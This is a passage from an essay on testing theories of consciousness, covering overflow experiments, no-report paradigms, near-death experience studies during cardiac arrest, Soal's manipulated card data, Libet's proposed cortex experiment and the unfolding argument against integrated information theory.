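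Phillips's general reply to arguments of this kind is to accept whatever the experiment shows about the information people stored, but dispute the further assumption about which information they experienced. The same reply works equally well against Block's opponents. For example, one team found that people could judge how varied the colours were in rows they had not been asked to report. Emily Ward and colleagues then secretly shuffled the colours within those rows without changing their variety. Participants did not notice, and most said they had only a general sense of colour.

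People's failure to report the individual colours, or to notice that they had moved, is weaker evidence than it seems that they had not experienced those colours. Believers in overflow would expect the same failure, because they also think that the individual colours never reached working memory, which both tasks require.

Block thinks we should ask which hypothesis best explains all the evidence, rather than wait for a decisive test. He compares this to estimating measurement error. Astronomers have only their measurements, but they can separate error from real variation in the moon's diameter by modelling both and seeing which combination fits best. This method is reasonable and could in principle favour either claim about access. But much of the argument for overflow depends on believing people who say they saw all the letters, and critics explain those reports differently.

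In 2012, Block bet that the dispute over whether experience requires access would be settled within ten years. In 2025, *Methodological issues in consciousness research* still called overflow a hot topic. *How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* extends Sperling's method from letters to natural images, but its authors say it provides no evidence about whether people experience everything before the cue.

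### The perfect experiment

Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett think no experiment could show that there is experience without access. Cohen and Dennett, in *Consciousness cannot be separated from function* (2011), aim their argument at several theories, including the neuroscientist Victor Lamme's theory of local recurrent processing. According to Lamme, we see something consciously when signals pass back and forth between visual areas of the brain. Access comes only when this exchange extends to the frontal cortex. Cohen and Dennett imagine the most favourable test such a theory could have:

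1. Surgeons isolate the areas of a patient's brain that process colour. Activity inside these areas continues exactly as before, but they can no longer send signals to higher areas.
2. The areas that process shape and movement, and those responsible for language, work normally.
3. The patient looks at a red apple, and the isolated areas respond to it as they always have.
4. He says that he sees an apple but no colour. When the investigators tell him about the activity in his colour areas, he answers that he is concentrating on the apple and has no experience of colour at all.
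5. Before the operation, this shade of red used to excite him. Now it does not, because the signals that would excite him cannot leave the isolated areas.
6. Everything that Lamme's theory requires for an experience of red is still present, so a defender has to say that the patient experiences red without having access to the experience.

Cohen and Dennett ask what could refute the theory if even this result could not. They conclude that any theory that separates experience from cognitive functions is outside science. Connecting a loudspeaker to the colour areas would not help, because a loudspeaker cannot select something to report or decide how to describe it. A device that could do both might report seeing red, but only because it had given the colour areas the functions they lacked.

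Lamme had already rejected the assumption that reports must settle whether someone had an experience. In *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), he argues for giving neural and behavioural measures equal weight. If recurrent processing accompanies experience in undisputed cases, a defender can treat it as evidence of experience in the patient too, whatever he tells us. Cohen and Dennett would ask why we should not call the isolated activity unconscious. People also had access to the experience in all the undisputed cases, so those cases cannot show that recurrent processing is enough without access.

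Phillips thinks the argument counts, at best, against experience that has no psychological function of any kind, which is less than Cohen and Dennett suppose. Suppose the patient became tense whenever he saw red, without knowing why. Cohen and Dennett would regard this as access, but by Phillips's definition it is not, because an emotional reaction is not a cognitive task such as reporting or reasoning. The tension might therefore be evidence of an experience without cognitive access. Phillips adds that it is equally unclear how anyone could confirm or falsify the claim that experience *requires* access.

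The patient's denial contradicts Lamme's theory only if we also assume that an attentive and sincere person who denies experiencing a colour is not experiencing it. This auxiliary hypothesis is very close to the claim that there is no experience without access. People will regard the perfect experiment as a refutation of the theory if they accept the hypothesis, and as another example of experience without access if they reject it.

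Cohen and Dennett also go too far in saying that such theories can never be falsified. On Lamme's theory, local recurrent processing is both necessary and sufficient for conscious vision. If someone reported a vivid experience of red while her visual areas showed no recurrent processing, the report would count against the theory. Only the claim that recurrent processing is sufficient without access cannot be tested this way.

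### Watching the eyes instead of asking

Some researchers have tried to study experience without asking for reports. Their *no-report paradigms* often use binocular rivalry, which occurs when each eye is shown a different picture. People usually see one picture for a few seconds, then the other, although neither has changed. If one eye is shown stripes moving left and the other stripes moving right, the person's eyes tend to follow whichever stripes she is seeing. Her pupils can also indicate which picture she sees. *Pupillometry* describes an experiment in which a dim flash was more likely to make the pupils contract if it reached the eye whose picture the person was currently seeing.

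Researchers first have to calibrate these signs against reports, because eye movements do not always match experience. If one set of stripes moves horizontally and the other vertically, the eyes move diagonally, but the person sees only one direction at a time. According to *Optokinetic nystagmus reflects perceptual directions in the onset binocular rivalry*, eye movements match experience much more closely when the stripes move in opposite directions. Researchers could only find this out by asking people which way the stripes seemed to move.

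*Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks* used faces so faint that people noticed them only about half the time. Participants reported on faces in some parts of the screen and ignored identical faces in others. The researchers used pupil changes and eye movements to infer which of the ignored faces people had seen. This inference is sound only if seeing a face comes with the same pupil changes and eye movements whether or not people have to report it.

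Any errors in the reports can carry over into the calibration. *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’* (Sandberg and Overgaard, 2025) discusses experiments by Fahrenfort and colleagues. In these experiments, punishing participants with sounds or the loss of money changed the criteria they used to rate how clearly they perceived something. A rating of "unclear" may therefore partly reflect how cautious someone is.

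When Stefan Frässle and colleagues compared rivalry with and without reports, they found differences in frontal activity mainly when participants had to report. This suggests that some of the frontal activity in earlier studies came from reporting rather than seeing. But to isolate whatever causes the switches in rivalry, they had subtracted the activity that occurred when the picture on the screen really changed. Phillips points out that if seeing any picture requires frontal activity, that activity would occur in both conditions and cancel out.

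Block has a different objection, which he calls the "bored monkey" problem. A participant with nothing to do may think about what she is seeing, and her thoughts may change whenever the picture does. As *The exclusionary approach to consciousness* explains, movement to the left might regularly prompt different thoughts from movement to the right. Removing the report would therefore not remove the thinking. She could also have told the experimenters what she saw if they had asked, so she still had access to it.

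Block therefore proposes *no-cognition* paradigms, in which nothing about the experience attracts attention. His example is a rivalry experiment by Jan Brascamp and colleagues. The two eyes were shown different sets of moving dots, so similar that participants did not notice when their perception switched between them. These switches produced less of a difference in frontal activity than noticeable ones. According to *The No-Report Paradigm*, Phillips and Morales reply that this may show that switches do not start in frontal areas, but not that frontal areas play no part in awareness of them. A more basic difficulty is that if people cannot notice a switch, it is hard to establish that their experience changed at all.

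Schlicht argues in *A methodological dilemma for investigating consciousness empirically* (2018) that researchers who rely on reports may mistake the brain activity involved in thinking and reporting for the neural correlate of an experience, while those who rely on other signs may mistake unconscious processing for it. *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli* shows that the second risk is real. Because these cells also encode suppressed images, their response to a face does not establish that the face was consciously seen.

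### Assuming that nothing is hidden

Gamez (2014), in *The measurement of consciousness*, proposes that researchers assume all of a person's conscious states are available for report during an experiment on the correlates of consciousness. The person doesn't have to report them all at once. In principle, investigators could put the brain into a particular state, ask one question, restore the same state and ask another, until they had a complete description.

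According to Gamez, this assumption can't be tested, because any experiment that compares conscious with unconscious brain states has to make it. If "ghostly ecosystems of unreportable consciousnesses" existed in the supposedly unconscious brain, the comparison would be worthless. He limits the assumption to experiments and thinks inaccessible experiences elsewhere are possible, even likely. Once researchers have identified the correlates of consciousness, they could use them to predict such experiences, for example in people with brain damage. These predictions could count against the claim that there is "no experience without access", even though the experiments behind them assume a version of it.

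Rosseinsky (2015), in *The measurement of consciousness*, objects that making Gamez's assumption can mean choosing between theories before anyone collects data. Suppose an early visual area represents a scene in fine detail and passes a coarser version to a later area, and that reports depend only on the later area. On one theory, experience correlates with activity in the early area, so people experience details that they can never report. On the other, experience correlates with activity in the later area, and people can report everything they experience. Both theories predict the same brain activity and the same reports, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer the second theory, but anyone who makes Gamez's assumption has to choose it.

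On a third theory, both areas contribute to experience. Gamez suggests comparing brain activity when people see something with activity when they imagine it, because activity common to both is likely to be a correlate of consciousness. Rosseinsky replies that imagining a scene might activate only the later area. The imagined scene would then be less detailed than the seen one, but the person could not report the difference. Investigators who assumed that reports were complete would conclude that the two experiences were the same and wrongly reject the third theory.

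Rosseinsky accepts that Gamez's framework is consistent, and Gamez acknowledges that its results hold only given its assumptions. An experiment within the framework therefore cannot be evidence that there are no hidden experiences.

The assumption that people can report their experiences matters less for refuting the neural-cause claim than for defending it. If investigators could establish that one reported experience had no neural cause, they would refute the claim, however many other experiences went unreported. But if a hundred patients wake from deep anaesthesia with nothing to report, a defender can conclude that none of them had an experience without a neural cause only by assuming that they could have reported it.

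## Showing that no neural cause was present

Investigators cannot check every neural event to rule out a neural cause of a patient's experience, so they have looked for a condition in which the whole brain should be too inactive to cause any experience. The best-studied candidate is cardiac arrest. When the heart stops, the brain loses its blood supply, and an electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, normally goes flat within seconds.

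Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *A neuroscientific model of near-death experiences*, estimate that 10 to 23 per cent of cardiac-arrest survivors report a *near-death experience*, which may include deep peace, a tunnel, a bright light or a view of their own body from above. If one of these experiences took place while the brain was inactive, and no earlier brain activity caused it, the neural-cause claim would be false.

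### Pictures facing the ceiling

Sam Parnia, a critical-care physician, led the two best-known attempts to test such accounts. *AWARE-AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Spearpoint and colleagues, 2014) describes the first, AWARE, in which fifteen hospitals in Britain, the United States and Austria put up high shelves in rooms where staff were likely to resuscitate people. Each shelf held a picture facing upwards, visible from the ceiling but not from the bed. *AWAreness during REsuscitation* (Parnia, Keshavarz Shirazi and colleagues, 2023) describes the second, AWARE II, in which staff brought a tablet computer to the bedside to display a picture above the patient, and headphones played words. The researchers also monitored the brain's electrical activity and oxygen level.

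| | AWARE | AWARE II |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 15 | 25 |
| Cardiac arrests | 2,060 | 567 |
| Survivors | 330 | 53 |
| Survivors interviewed | 140, of whom 101 had a second interview | 28 |
| Near-death experiences | 9 | 6 |
| Patients who identified a hidden picture | 0 | 0 |

AWARE hardly tested its shelves. According to the Psi Encyclopedia's *AWARE NDE Studies*, published by the Society for Psychical Research, 78 per cent of the cardiac arrests happened in rooms without shelves. Two patients described seeing and hearing their own resuscitation, but neither was resuscitated in a room with a picture.

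One of the two was too ill for further interviews. The other, a man of 57, remembered hearing an automated voice repeat "shock the patient", and then looking down from a corner of the room at his own body, a nurse and a stocky bald man in blue scrubs and a blue hat. Medical records confirmed that staff had used a defibrillator with an automated voice, and that a man fitting that description had taken part in the resuscitation. Parnia and his colleagues calculated that the patient had been aware for up to three minutes of the arrest, when, in their words, "cerebral function was not expected". But they had not recorded his EEG, so they had to infer from what usually happens in an arrest that his brain was inactive.

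In AWARE II, one of the 28 people interviewed identified the words played through the headphones. EEG recordings showed rhythms compatible with consciousness as late as 35 to 60 minutes into cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), even though the brain's oxygen level averaged only 43 per cent, when 60 to 80 per cent is normal. Parnia and colleagues suggest that these rhythms may be a biomarker of near-death experiences. Bruce Greyson, a psychiatrist who devised a standard questionnaire for such experiences, objected on CNN that the patients who showed the rhythms were not the ones who reported the experiences.

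Huppert, Roellke and colleagues (2026), in *Relationship between cortical electrical responsiveness and changes in regional cerebral oxygenation*, monitored 85 cardiac arrests and obtained readable EEGs from 53. Widespread suppression of activity was the most common pattern, at 47 per cent, but near-normal rhythms made up 40 per cent and abnormal activity the rest. Slow rhythms appeared with brain oxygen as low as 16 per cent. Suppression sometimes gave way to near-normal activity, so a brain that shows suppressed activity ten minutes into an arrest may be active again at twenty.

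These findings make cardiac arrest a poorer test of the neural-cause claim than it first appeared. Chest compressions send some blood to the brain, so a patient's memory from "during the arrest" may come from a period when many neurons were working.

### Before, during or after

Even a completely silent interval would be useless as evidence if the experience happened outside it, for example as the patient was losing consciousness or hours later as the brain recovered. The AWARE interviewers spoke to some patients within days, but reached others by telephone three to twelve months after the arrest. Many of the memories they collected were of things other than near-death experiences, such as animals, plants, being persecuted, or events that probably happened after the patients had recovered.

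We cannot tell from the content of a near-death experience when it happened. Martial and colleagues note that people report very similar experiences after fainting, taking drugs or narrowly avoiding a traffic accident. A report of a tunnel and a bright light is therefore not evidence that the person's heart had stopped.

An outside event can date an experience, as the automated voice did for the man in AWARE and a beep does for a participant in Hurlburt's experience sampling. But the voice dates only the moment he heard it, and he was unsure whether it had really spoken. We have only his memory that the view from the corner came just after it. He also met the bald man the next day and recognised him, so part of what he remembered about the bald man's appearance may have come from that meeting.

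If he did hear the sound, the simplest explanation is that his ears and auditory cortex were working. Martial, Fritz and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to ‘Limitations of neurocentric models for near-death experiences’*, find it plausible that some patients in these states remain covertly aware of their surroundings, as some apparently unconscious people do under general anaesthesia. An accurate memory of a sound would then be evidence of brain activity that the doctors had missed.

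### What a flat line leaves out

Even if an outside event places an experience within a period when the EEG was flat, some neurons may still have been active. A scalp electrode mainly detects large groups of neurons near the brain's surface that are active in step, and it can miss a small or deep group. Martial and her colleagues object that their critics infer "absent cortical activity" from a silent EEG, despite the method's limited depth and spatial resolution.

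In 2013, Daniel Kroeger, Bogdan Florea and Florin Amzica described a patient in a deep coma after oxygen deprivation, also receiving strong medication, whose EEG showed an unfamiliar pattern of sharp waves. They then gave cats enough anaesthetic to flatten the EEG and increased the dose. Similar waves appeared, and the researchers used electrodes inside the brain to trace them to the hippocampus, a deep structure involved in memory. The hippocampus can therefore generate activity in a coma deeper than the one that silences the cortex.

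However, the cats' hearts were beating, whereas in cardiac arrest the deep structures lose their blood supply too. This loss is the best argument for treating the arrested brain as inactive, because the argument does not depend on the EEG. But *Lapses of the Heart*, a study of what patients remember after an arrest, points out that areas with no blood flow, low flow and increased flow may coexist for a time, which could allow brief activity in some places. The study also mentions experiments on rodents, and one human case, in which coordinated rhythms continued briefly after circulation stopped.

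In 2013, Jimo Borjigin's group at the University of Michigan stopped the hearts of nine anaesthetised rats. Within about 30 seconds, all nine showed a surge of highly synchronised gamma activity, a fast rhythm often associated with conscious processing. In 2023 the group published recordings from four comatose patients whose doctors had withdrawn their ventilators. Two showed a surge in gamma activity, partly in regions at the back of the brain that some researchers connect with conscious experience.

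Only two of the four patients had a surge, which is a very small sample, and both had a history of seizures. All four died, so nobody knows whether either of those two experienced anything. Still, a defender of the neural-cause claim does not need to prove that a gamma surge causes near-death experiences. To resist a refutation, it is enough that a dying brain may produce a burst of organised activity around the time people had assumed it was shutting down.

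But the defender cannot yet say what the cause is. Delgado-Ron (2026) observes in *Reappraising the claims of evolutionary continuity between thanatosis and near-death experiences* that nobody has found a specific neural correlate of near-death experiences, and that we know of these experiences only through language. Researchers have proposed several candidates for the neural cause, but nobody has matched a neural recording to an experience.

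### Stopping the circulation on purpose

Emergencies are hard to study because nobody can prepare the equipment and most patients die. Surgeons who repair the aorta sometimes cool the patient to around 20 °C and stop the circulation deliberately. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) studied 36 such patients and interviewed 35 of them, typically about six days after the operation. A tablet displayed one of ten pictures, and headphones played "Apple, Pear, Banana" every five minutes, starting five minutes after the circulation stopped.

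Nobody remembered the picture or the words. When the interviewers asked for the first three fruits that came to mind, three people named the right ones, which the study treats as possible unconscious learning. But apples and bananas are among the first fruits most people think of, and the study had no comparison group of patients who had heard nothing.

Three patients remembered other things. One recalled a conversation with God, and another recalled a nurse trying three times to take blood from his wrist after the operation. The nurse told him she had not tried. The equipment produced usable EEGs for only nine of the 36 patients, and those three patients were not among them. In three of the nine, slow *delta* waves appeared while the circulation was stopped, although the recordings were flat just before and again afterwards.

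This design comes much closer to what a refutation needs than either AWARE study, because the surgeons know to the minute when blood flow stopped. A larger study with working electrodes might find a patient who remembers something that can be dated to a period when the EEG was flat. How strong would that evidence be?

### The value of a search that finds nothing

The answer depends on how likely the search was to find a neural cause if there was one. Let N be the statement that a given experience had a neural cause, and suppose we start out 90 per cent confident of N. Let d be the probability that the search would detect such a cause. If there was no neural cause, assume that the search is certain to find nothing. By Bayes's theorem, the probability of N after an empty search is:

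P(N | nothing found) = 0.9(1 − d) / [0.9(1 − d) + 0.1]

A poor search, which would detect a cause 30 per cent of the time, hardly changes anything:

0.9 × 0.7 / (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1) = 0.63 / 0.73 ≈ 0.86

With 95 per cent detection, the same empty result is strong evidence:

0.9 × 0.05 / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.145 ≈ 0.31

A flat line from a strip of electrodes on the forehead may belong with the first search. Repeating the recording with the same strip would not help much either, because the strip would miss the same deep structures each time. To improve the search, investigators would have to add a method that doesn't miss the same structures.

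Uncertainty about when a neural cause would have occurred weakens even a good search. Suppose a method detects 95 per cent of neural causes that occur during the interval examined. If the experience had a neural cause, but there is only an even chance that it occurred in that interval, the method has a 47.5 per cent chance of detecting it. Finding nothing then lowers the probability of N only to about 0.83.

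The conclusion also depends on the starting probability of N. Many neuroscientists would put it well above 0.9, given how reliably changes in the brain change experience. Someone who starts at 0.999 will still be at 0.98 after a search with 95 per cent detection finds nothing, and would need 99.9 per cent detection to end up undecided. This person need not be dogmatic, since a sufficiently good search would change their mind. However, nobody knows what d is for an arrested brain. Investigators can measure how often an EEG detects the activity behind ordinary experiences, but the cause of an experience during an arrest might be smaller, deeper or briefer.

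### If somebody named the picture

AWARE II's tablet was meant to provide a different kind of evidence. The visual target was one of ten pictures, so a blind guess would be right one time in ten. If all 28 interviewees had guessed, the probability of at least one correct answer would have been 1 − 0.9²⁸, or about 95 per cent. A single correct answer would therefore have been very weak evidence. Researchers would need a run of correct answers, or a picture too unusual for anyone to guess, together with good evidence that no nurse had seen the picture and mentioned it.

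Hits that met these conditions would show that patients had acquired information by some unknown route. They would also date at least part of the experience, because the tablet displayed the picture only during the resuscitation. But they would not show that the experience had no neural cause, because the information might have entered the patient's brain, which might then have caused the experience. Broad describes how telepathy could be compatible with the dependence of mind on brain in this way, provided that a brain event in the receiver is a condition of what the receiver comes to know. A hit would instead contradict a separate principle that Broad lists, that we can perceive a physical thing only through sensations it produces in us.

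The absence of hits is also inconclusive. Only six of AWARE II's interviewees had the relevant kind of experience, and a person who really was floating near the ceiling might look at the doctors rather than a tablet.

Some researchers think existing cases are already strong enough. They rely on *veridical perceptions*, details that patients report from a near-death experience and that other people later confirm. In an often-repeated example from a Dutch study of 344 cardiac patients, a man correctly described what had happened to his dentures while he was unconscious. *The veridical Near-Death Experience Scale*, a 2025 proposal for grading such cases, describes them as among the most compelling and controversial in the field, because some patients seem to have had no normal way of perceiving what they described.

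The philosophy thesis *Is physicalism "really" true?* uses a similar argument against the view that everything is physical or a consequence of physical facts. It presents experimental evidence that physical events sometimes have non-physical causes, and concludes that this evidence already falsifies the view. A physicalist could wait for future physics to explain the results, but according to the thesis this is a weak position, because nobody can ever show that the wait has been long enough.

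That complaint is fair, and it would apply equally to someone who postponed judgement on every awkward case about the brain. But accurate stories get repeated and inaccurate ones are forgotten, so a hundred confirmed details from a collection of cases mean little unless we also know how many details were wrong. A prospective study such as AWARE II records both. It has so far found one correct identification of a sound and none of a picture. AWARE II concludes that research has neither proved nor disproved patients' claims of awareness in relation to death, according to Medical Xpress (2023).

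Greyson (2023), in *Response to Editorial “Should IANDS Endorse a Post-Physicalist Worldview?”*, argues that the International Association for Near-Death Studies (IANDS) should not endorse any particular worldview, but should continue to treat near-death experiences as important and call for more research.

### A model that assumes the answer

Martial and her colleagues' NEPTUNE model is the most detailed neural account so far. When the blood supply fails, oxygen and glucose run short and carbon dioxide builds up, which makes the brain more acidic. Neurons lose the energy they need to keep their electrical balance, become more excitable and release large amounts of neurotransmitter. In suffocating rats, serotonin rose to as much as 100 to 200 times its normal level. Martial and her colleagues attribute the feeling of peace to one type of serotonin receptor and the visions to another. They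 attribute the sense of leaving one's body to disturbed activity near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, where stimulation made Blanke's patient see herself from above.

Each step has some support, but much of it comes from animals, drug studies or patients whose hearts were beating. Greyson and his colleague Marieta Pehlivanova praised the work but wrote that missing data and other flaws "temper our enthusiasm for the model", according to the UVA School of Medicine. Parnia and his colleagues prefer their own hypothesis that oxygen loss removes the brain's normal inhibition and activates "dormant pathways". The Liège group replies in *Reply to ‘Recalled experiences of death’* that nobody has found such pathways in humans or animals. It also argues that these patients had not died, because doctors define death as the irreversible loss of all brain function.

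In their 2025 review, Martial and colleagues exclude theories on which the mind can work apart from the brain, citing a lack of evidence and a "fundamental tenet" of neuroscience that experience arises from the brain. This is a reasonable way to build a model, but the model can then support the tenet only indirectly, by showing that researchers who accept it can explain more and more about these experiences. Martial and colleagues add that the few studies designed to test the excluded theories could not rule out other explanations. A critic can accept that too, since the AWARE studies could not have shown that neural causes were absent, whatever the patients had said.

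### Broad's questions and Soal's cards

Broad proposed a useful order in which to examine any event that seems to violate an accepted principle:

1. Did it happen, and did people observe it accurately and describe it correctly?
2. If so, could it be a coincidence?
3. If not, can known agents and laws explain it?
4. If not, could agents or laws that nobody has yet recognised explain it without breaking the principle?

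An event is an exception only if it holds up under all four questions. The AWARE case may fail the third, because the man may have heard the defibrillator and seen the staff. Gamma surges, which hardly anyone expected before 2013, show how much room for doubt the fourth leaves.

Broad thought that one series of experiments had passed. The mathematician S. G. Soal had asked Basil Shackleton to guess which of five animals was on a card that someone in the next room was looking at. Shackleton's guesses tended to match the *next* card, which that person turned up about two and a half seconds later. Broad put the odds against this happening by chance at around 10³⁵ to 1. He wrote that there could be "no doubt" that the events had happened as described, and concluded that they conflicted with at least one of his principles, notably that an event cannot have effects before it happens.

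He had said that a sceptic can always suspect a mistake or fraud in a single unrepeatable case, however good the evidence looks. He trusted experiments more because researchers can repeat them thousands of times, with independent witnesses and elaborate checks on the records.

The weak point of the experiments was Soal's records. One of the people who looked at the cards had said during the experiments that she saw him altering figures. In 1978, seven years after Broad's death, the statistician Betty Markwick published a computer-assisted analysis of the lists that determined the order of the cards. She found that Soal had reused sequences of digits and occasionally inserted extra ones, most of which coincided with Shackleton's correct guesses. When she removed the extra digits, Shackleton's score fell to chance. Even parapsychologists who had relied on Soal's results generally accepted that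 he had manipulated the data.

Odds of 10³⁵ to 1 are relevant only to Broad's second question. They make coincidence an absurd explanation, but they do not help us choose between precognition and tampering, since either would produce a huge excess of correct guesses. If tampering was a thousand times more likely than precognition before the experiment, it was still a thousand times more likely afterwards. A near-death study could go wrong in the same way without dishonesty, for example if a staff member described the picture within a patient's hearing. This is one reason a falsifying hypothesis has to pass tests in other people's laboratories.

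In any case, Soal's results would not have refuted the claim that mind depends on brain. Broad thought that the best communications from mediums, taken at face value, would "flatly" contradict that claim, because they suggest that a person's experiences continue after death. But he left the matter open, partly because of the card experiments. If living people can acquire knowledge by telepathy or precognition, a medium might have learned the facts that way and dramatised them as messages from the dead.

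### A slab of cortex on its own

The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet, best known for his experiments on the timing of decisions, proposed a test that does not require a silent brain. In *A Testable Field Theory of Mind-Brain Interaction* (1994), he suggested that neural activity gives rise to a "conscious mental field", which unifies our experience and can influence neurons in turn. If this field exists, it should be able to connect parts of the brain that no nerve fibres connect. Libet's set-up has four steps:

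1. A surgeon finds a patient who has to have a piece of cortex removed anyway, and who can stay awake during the operation.
2. The surgeon cuts every neural connection between this slab and the rest of the brain, but leaves it in place with its blood vessels intact.
3. Because cortex without its normal inputs falls into a state resembling coma, the researchers use electrical or chemical stimulation to restore something like waking activity in the slab.
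4. They stimulate the slab again, in a way that would have produced a sensation before the cuts, and ask the patient what she feels.

If the patient reported the sensation whenever they stimulated the slab, and only then, something other than nerve fibres would have carried an influence from the slab to the areas that control her speech. That could be Libet's field, but it could also be electric current or chemicals leaking across the cut, and Libet recognised the need to rule these out. Such leaks are a real possibility. In 2019, Chia-Chu Chiang and colleagues reported that slow waves in a slice of mouse hippocampus could cross a complete cut if the two halves lay close together, apparently through the electric field.

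A positive result would be strong evidence against the assumption that neurons affect speech only through known physical processes, but it would not refute the neural-cause claim. The slab is made of neurons, and its activity would have caused the sensation. Libet's field depends on neural activity, so his theory does not imply that experience can occur without a neural cause.

If the patient reported nothing, the field theory would become somewhat less plausible. Its defenders could reply that the slab was not properly awake, or that such a small area contributes too little to the field. Activity in the slab might also have produced a separate experience that the patient had no access to and nobody could report.

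Libet died in 2007 without carrying out the experiment, and apparently nobody has published an attempt since. Surgeons already perform a much larger version of the second step. In a *hemispherotomy*, a treatment for severe epilepsy, they disconnect most of one hemisphere from the rest of the brain and leave it in the skull with its blood supply. In 2025, Michele Colombo and colleagues reported that in children who had had this operation, the disconnected cortex produced slow waves resembling those of deep sleep, even while the children were awake. Libet's third step, waking the isolated tissue, may therefore be the hardest part of his experiment.

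## When theory and report are compared: the substitution argument

Nobody can ask the disconnected half of a child's brain whether it feels anything. Researchers could answer the question with a theory that specified which brain activity goes with which experience, but they would first have to test the theory on people who can report their experiences. They would record a woman's brain activity, use the theory to predict her experience, and separately infer her experience from what she says or does. If the theory predicts that she sees a cat and she says she sees a dog, either the prediction or the inference is wrong.

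Theories of this kind are much more specific than the neural-cause claim, so they should be easier to refute. Some researchers now argue that most of them face a dilemma. A counterexample is always possible if a theory's predictions depend on something that can change while reports stay the same, but impossible if the predictions depend on the reports themselves.

### A measure of consciousness

The dilemma grew out of an objection to *integrated information theory* (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed. According to IIT, consciousness is a system's integrated cause-effect structure. The theory starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as unity. For example, we see the left and right halves of a scene in a single experience. Supporters infer that the physical system behind an experience must be unified too, with parts that affect one another. They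 measure integration with Φ (phi), which is roughly how much of the system's causal structure would be lost if we divided it into parts. The value of Φ gives the level of consciousness, and the form of the structure determines what the experience is like.

Hanson and Walker (2020) explain in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies* that Φ can be above zero only in a system with feedback, although feedback alone is not enough. In a network with feedback, one unit can influence another that influences it in return. In a *feedforward* network, signals travel in only one direction, so its Φ is zero and under IIT it is unconscious, whatever it can do. Part of the evidence for IIT comes from a practical stand-in for Φ, which is low in coma, higher in minimally conscious patients and highest in people who are awake.

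### Unfolding a brain

Both kinds of network are very flexible. With enough units, either can approximate any input-output function as closely as we like. Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019), in *The Unfolding Argument*, conclude that we can *unfold* any network with feedback into a feedforward one that gives the same outputs for the same inputs. Their argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they base on people's reports.
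2. For any network with feedback, there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can distinguish two such networks without measuring what goes on inside them.
4. Researchers cannot treat internal activity as a sign of consciousness from the outset, because they are trying to find out how the two are related.

If supporters of IIT accept that the unfolded network is conscious, their theory is false. If they deny it, no experiment can show that they are right, so Doerig and colleagues conclude that the theory is unscientific.

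Suppose surgeons replace the parts of a woman's brain that process sound with a feedforward implant. The implant receives the same nerve signals as the tissue it replaces and sends the same signals on, so the rest of her brain works as before. She still says she can hear the rain. If her experience of sound depends on feedback in the missing tissue, that experience has changed or disappeared, but nothing she says or does will reveal the difference.

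Engineers could also raise Φ without changing what a network does. They would start with a feedforward network, insert a device with a very high Φ that transforms the signals by some function g, and add a feedforward stage that applies the inverse, g⁻¹, so that the outputs stay the same. With the right device, the network could report seeing a cat while, according to IIT, it was experiencing the smell of ham.

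Doerig and colleagues accept that Φ may be higher in people who are awake. A feedforward network usually needs many more units than a recurrent one to do the same job, and space in the skull is limited. Φ could therefore be a useful sign of consciousness in humans without being identical to it. The objection also applies to Lamme's theory of recurrent processing. It is not meant to apply to theories that define consciousness by what a system does, such as GNWT, because a feedforward network can also broadcast a content by copying it from layer to layer and making it available to other networks at each step.

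### Two tollbooths

Nobody has unfolded a brain, but Hanson and Walker designed two circuits small enough to check by hand. Each controls a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after receiving eight quarters. To keep count, each circuit needs eight internal states, A to H, stored in three bits. The circuits differ only in which pattern of bits represents each state.

| State | Quarters received | Circuit with feedback | Feedforward circuit |
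|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 or 8 | 000 | 000 |
| B | 1 | 110 | 100 |
| C | 2 | 010 | 010 |
| D | 3 | 101 | 110 |
| E | 4 | 111 | 001 |
| F | 5 | 011 | 101 |
| G | 6 | 001 | 011 |
| H | 7 | 100 | 111 |

In the feedforward circuit, the first bit changes with every quarter. The second bit changes only if the first was 1, and the third only if the first two were both 1. A bit may depend on its own previous value and on earlier bits, but never on later ones.

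In the other circuit, the first and third bits affect each other. States C (010) and F (011) differ only in the third bit. In the next quarter, C becomes 101 and F becomes 001, so the third bit affects the first bit's next value. States B (110) and C (010) differ only in the first bit. In the next quarter, B becomes 010 and C becomes 101, so the first bit affects the third bit's next value.

Hanson and Walker calculated Φ for both circuits. It is above zero in all eight states of the circuit with feedback and zero in every state of the feedforward one. Both circuits have three bits, so the difference cannot be due to size or memory. Under IIT, these values imply that the tollbooth with feedback has a trace of consciousness and the other has none. Hardly anyone would infer from a tollbooth's behaviour that it is conscious, but the two behave identically, so whatever we infer about one we must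 also infer about the other. At least one of IIT's predictions must then conflict with that inference.

We can describe such a device at two levels. A *finite-state automaton* description gives the eight states and their order, which is the same for both tollbooths. A *combinatorial-state automaton* description also gives the bits, and researchers calculate Φ at this level. Hanson and Walker conclude that if we infer experience from behaviour, the tollbooths refute IIT. If we infer it from the bits, we are using the difference in Φ to justify a prediction based on Φ, so the theory cannot fail. They accuse supporters of IIT of using both standards. In the laboratory, these supporters treat sleep and people's reports as signs of experience, but they also accept that two systems could behave identically while only one is conscious.

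### The test in symbols

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, generalise the objection to other theories. Their model of an experiment uses the following symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | The class of physical systems that researchers could have tested |
| p | One of these systems in a particular state |
| O | All the datasets that the experiment could produce |
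| o | One dataset |
| obs | The measurement, which leads from p to the datasets it could produce |
| oᵢ | The internal data in o, such as a brain scan, from which the theory makes its prediction |
| oᵣ | The report data in o, such as a button press, from which the experimenter infers an experience |
| E | The set of possible experiences, according to the theory |
| pred(o) | The experiences in E that the theory allows, given o |
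| inf(o) | The experience in E that the experimenter infers from o |

One system can produce several datasets, because a scan and an EEG give different data and every measurement contains noise. A theory may also allow several experiences for the same dataset, so pred(o) is a set, while inf(o) is a single experience. There is a falsification at o if:

inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

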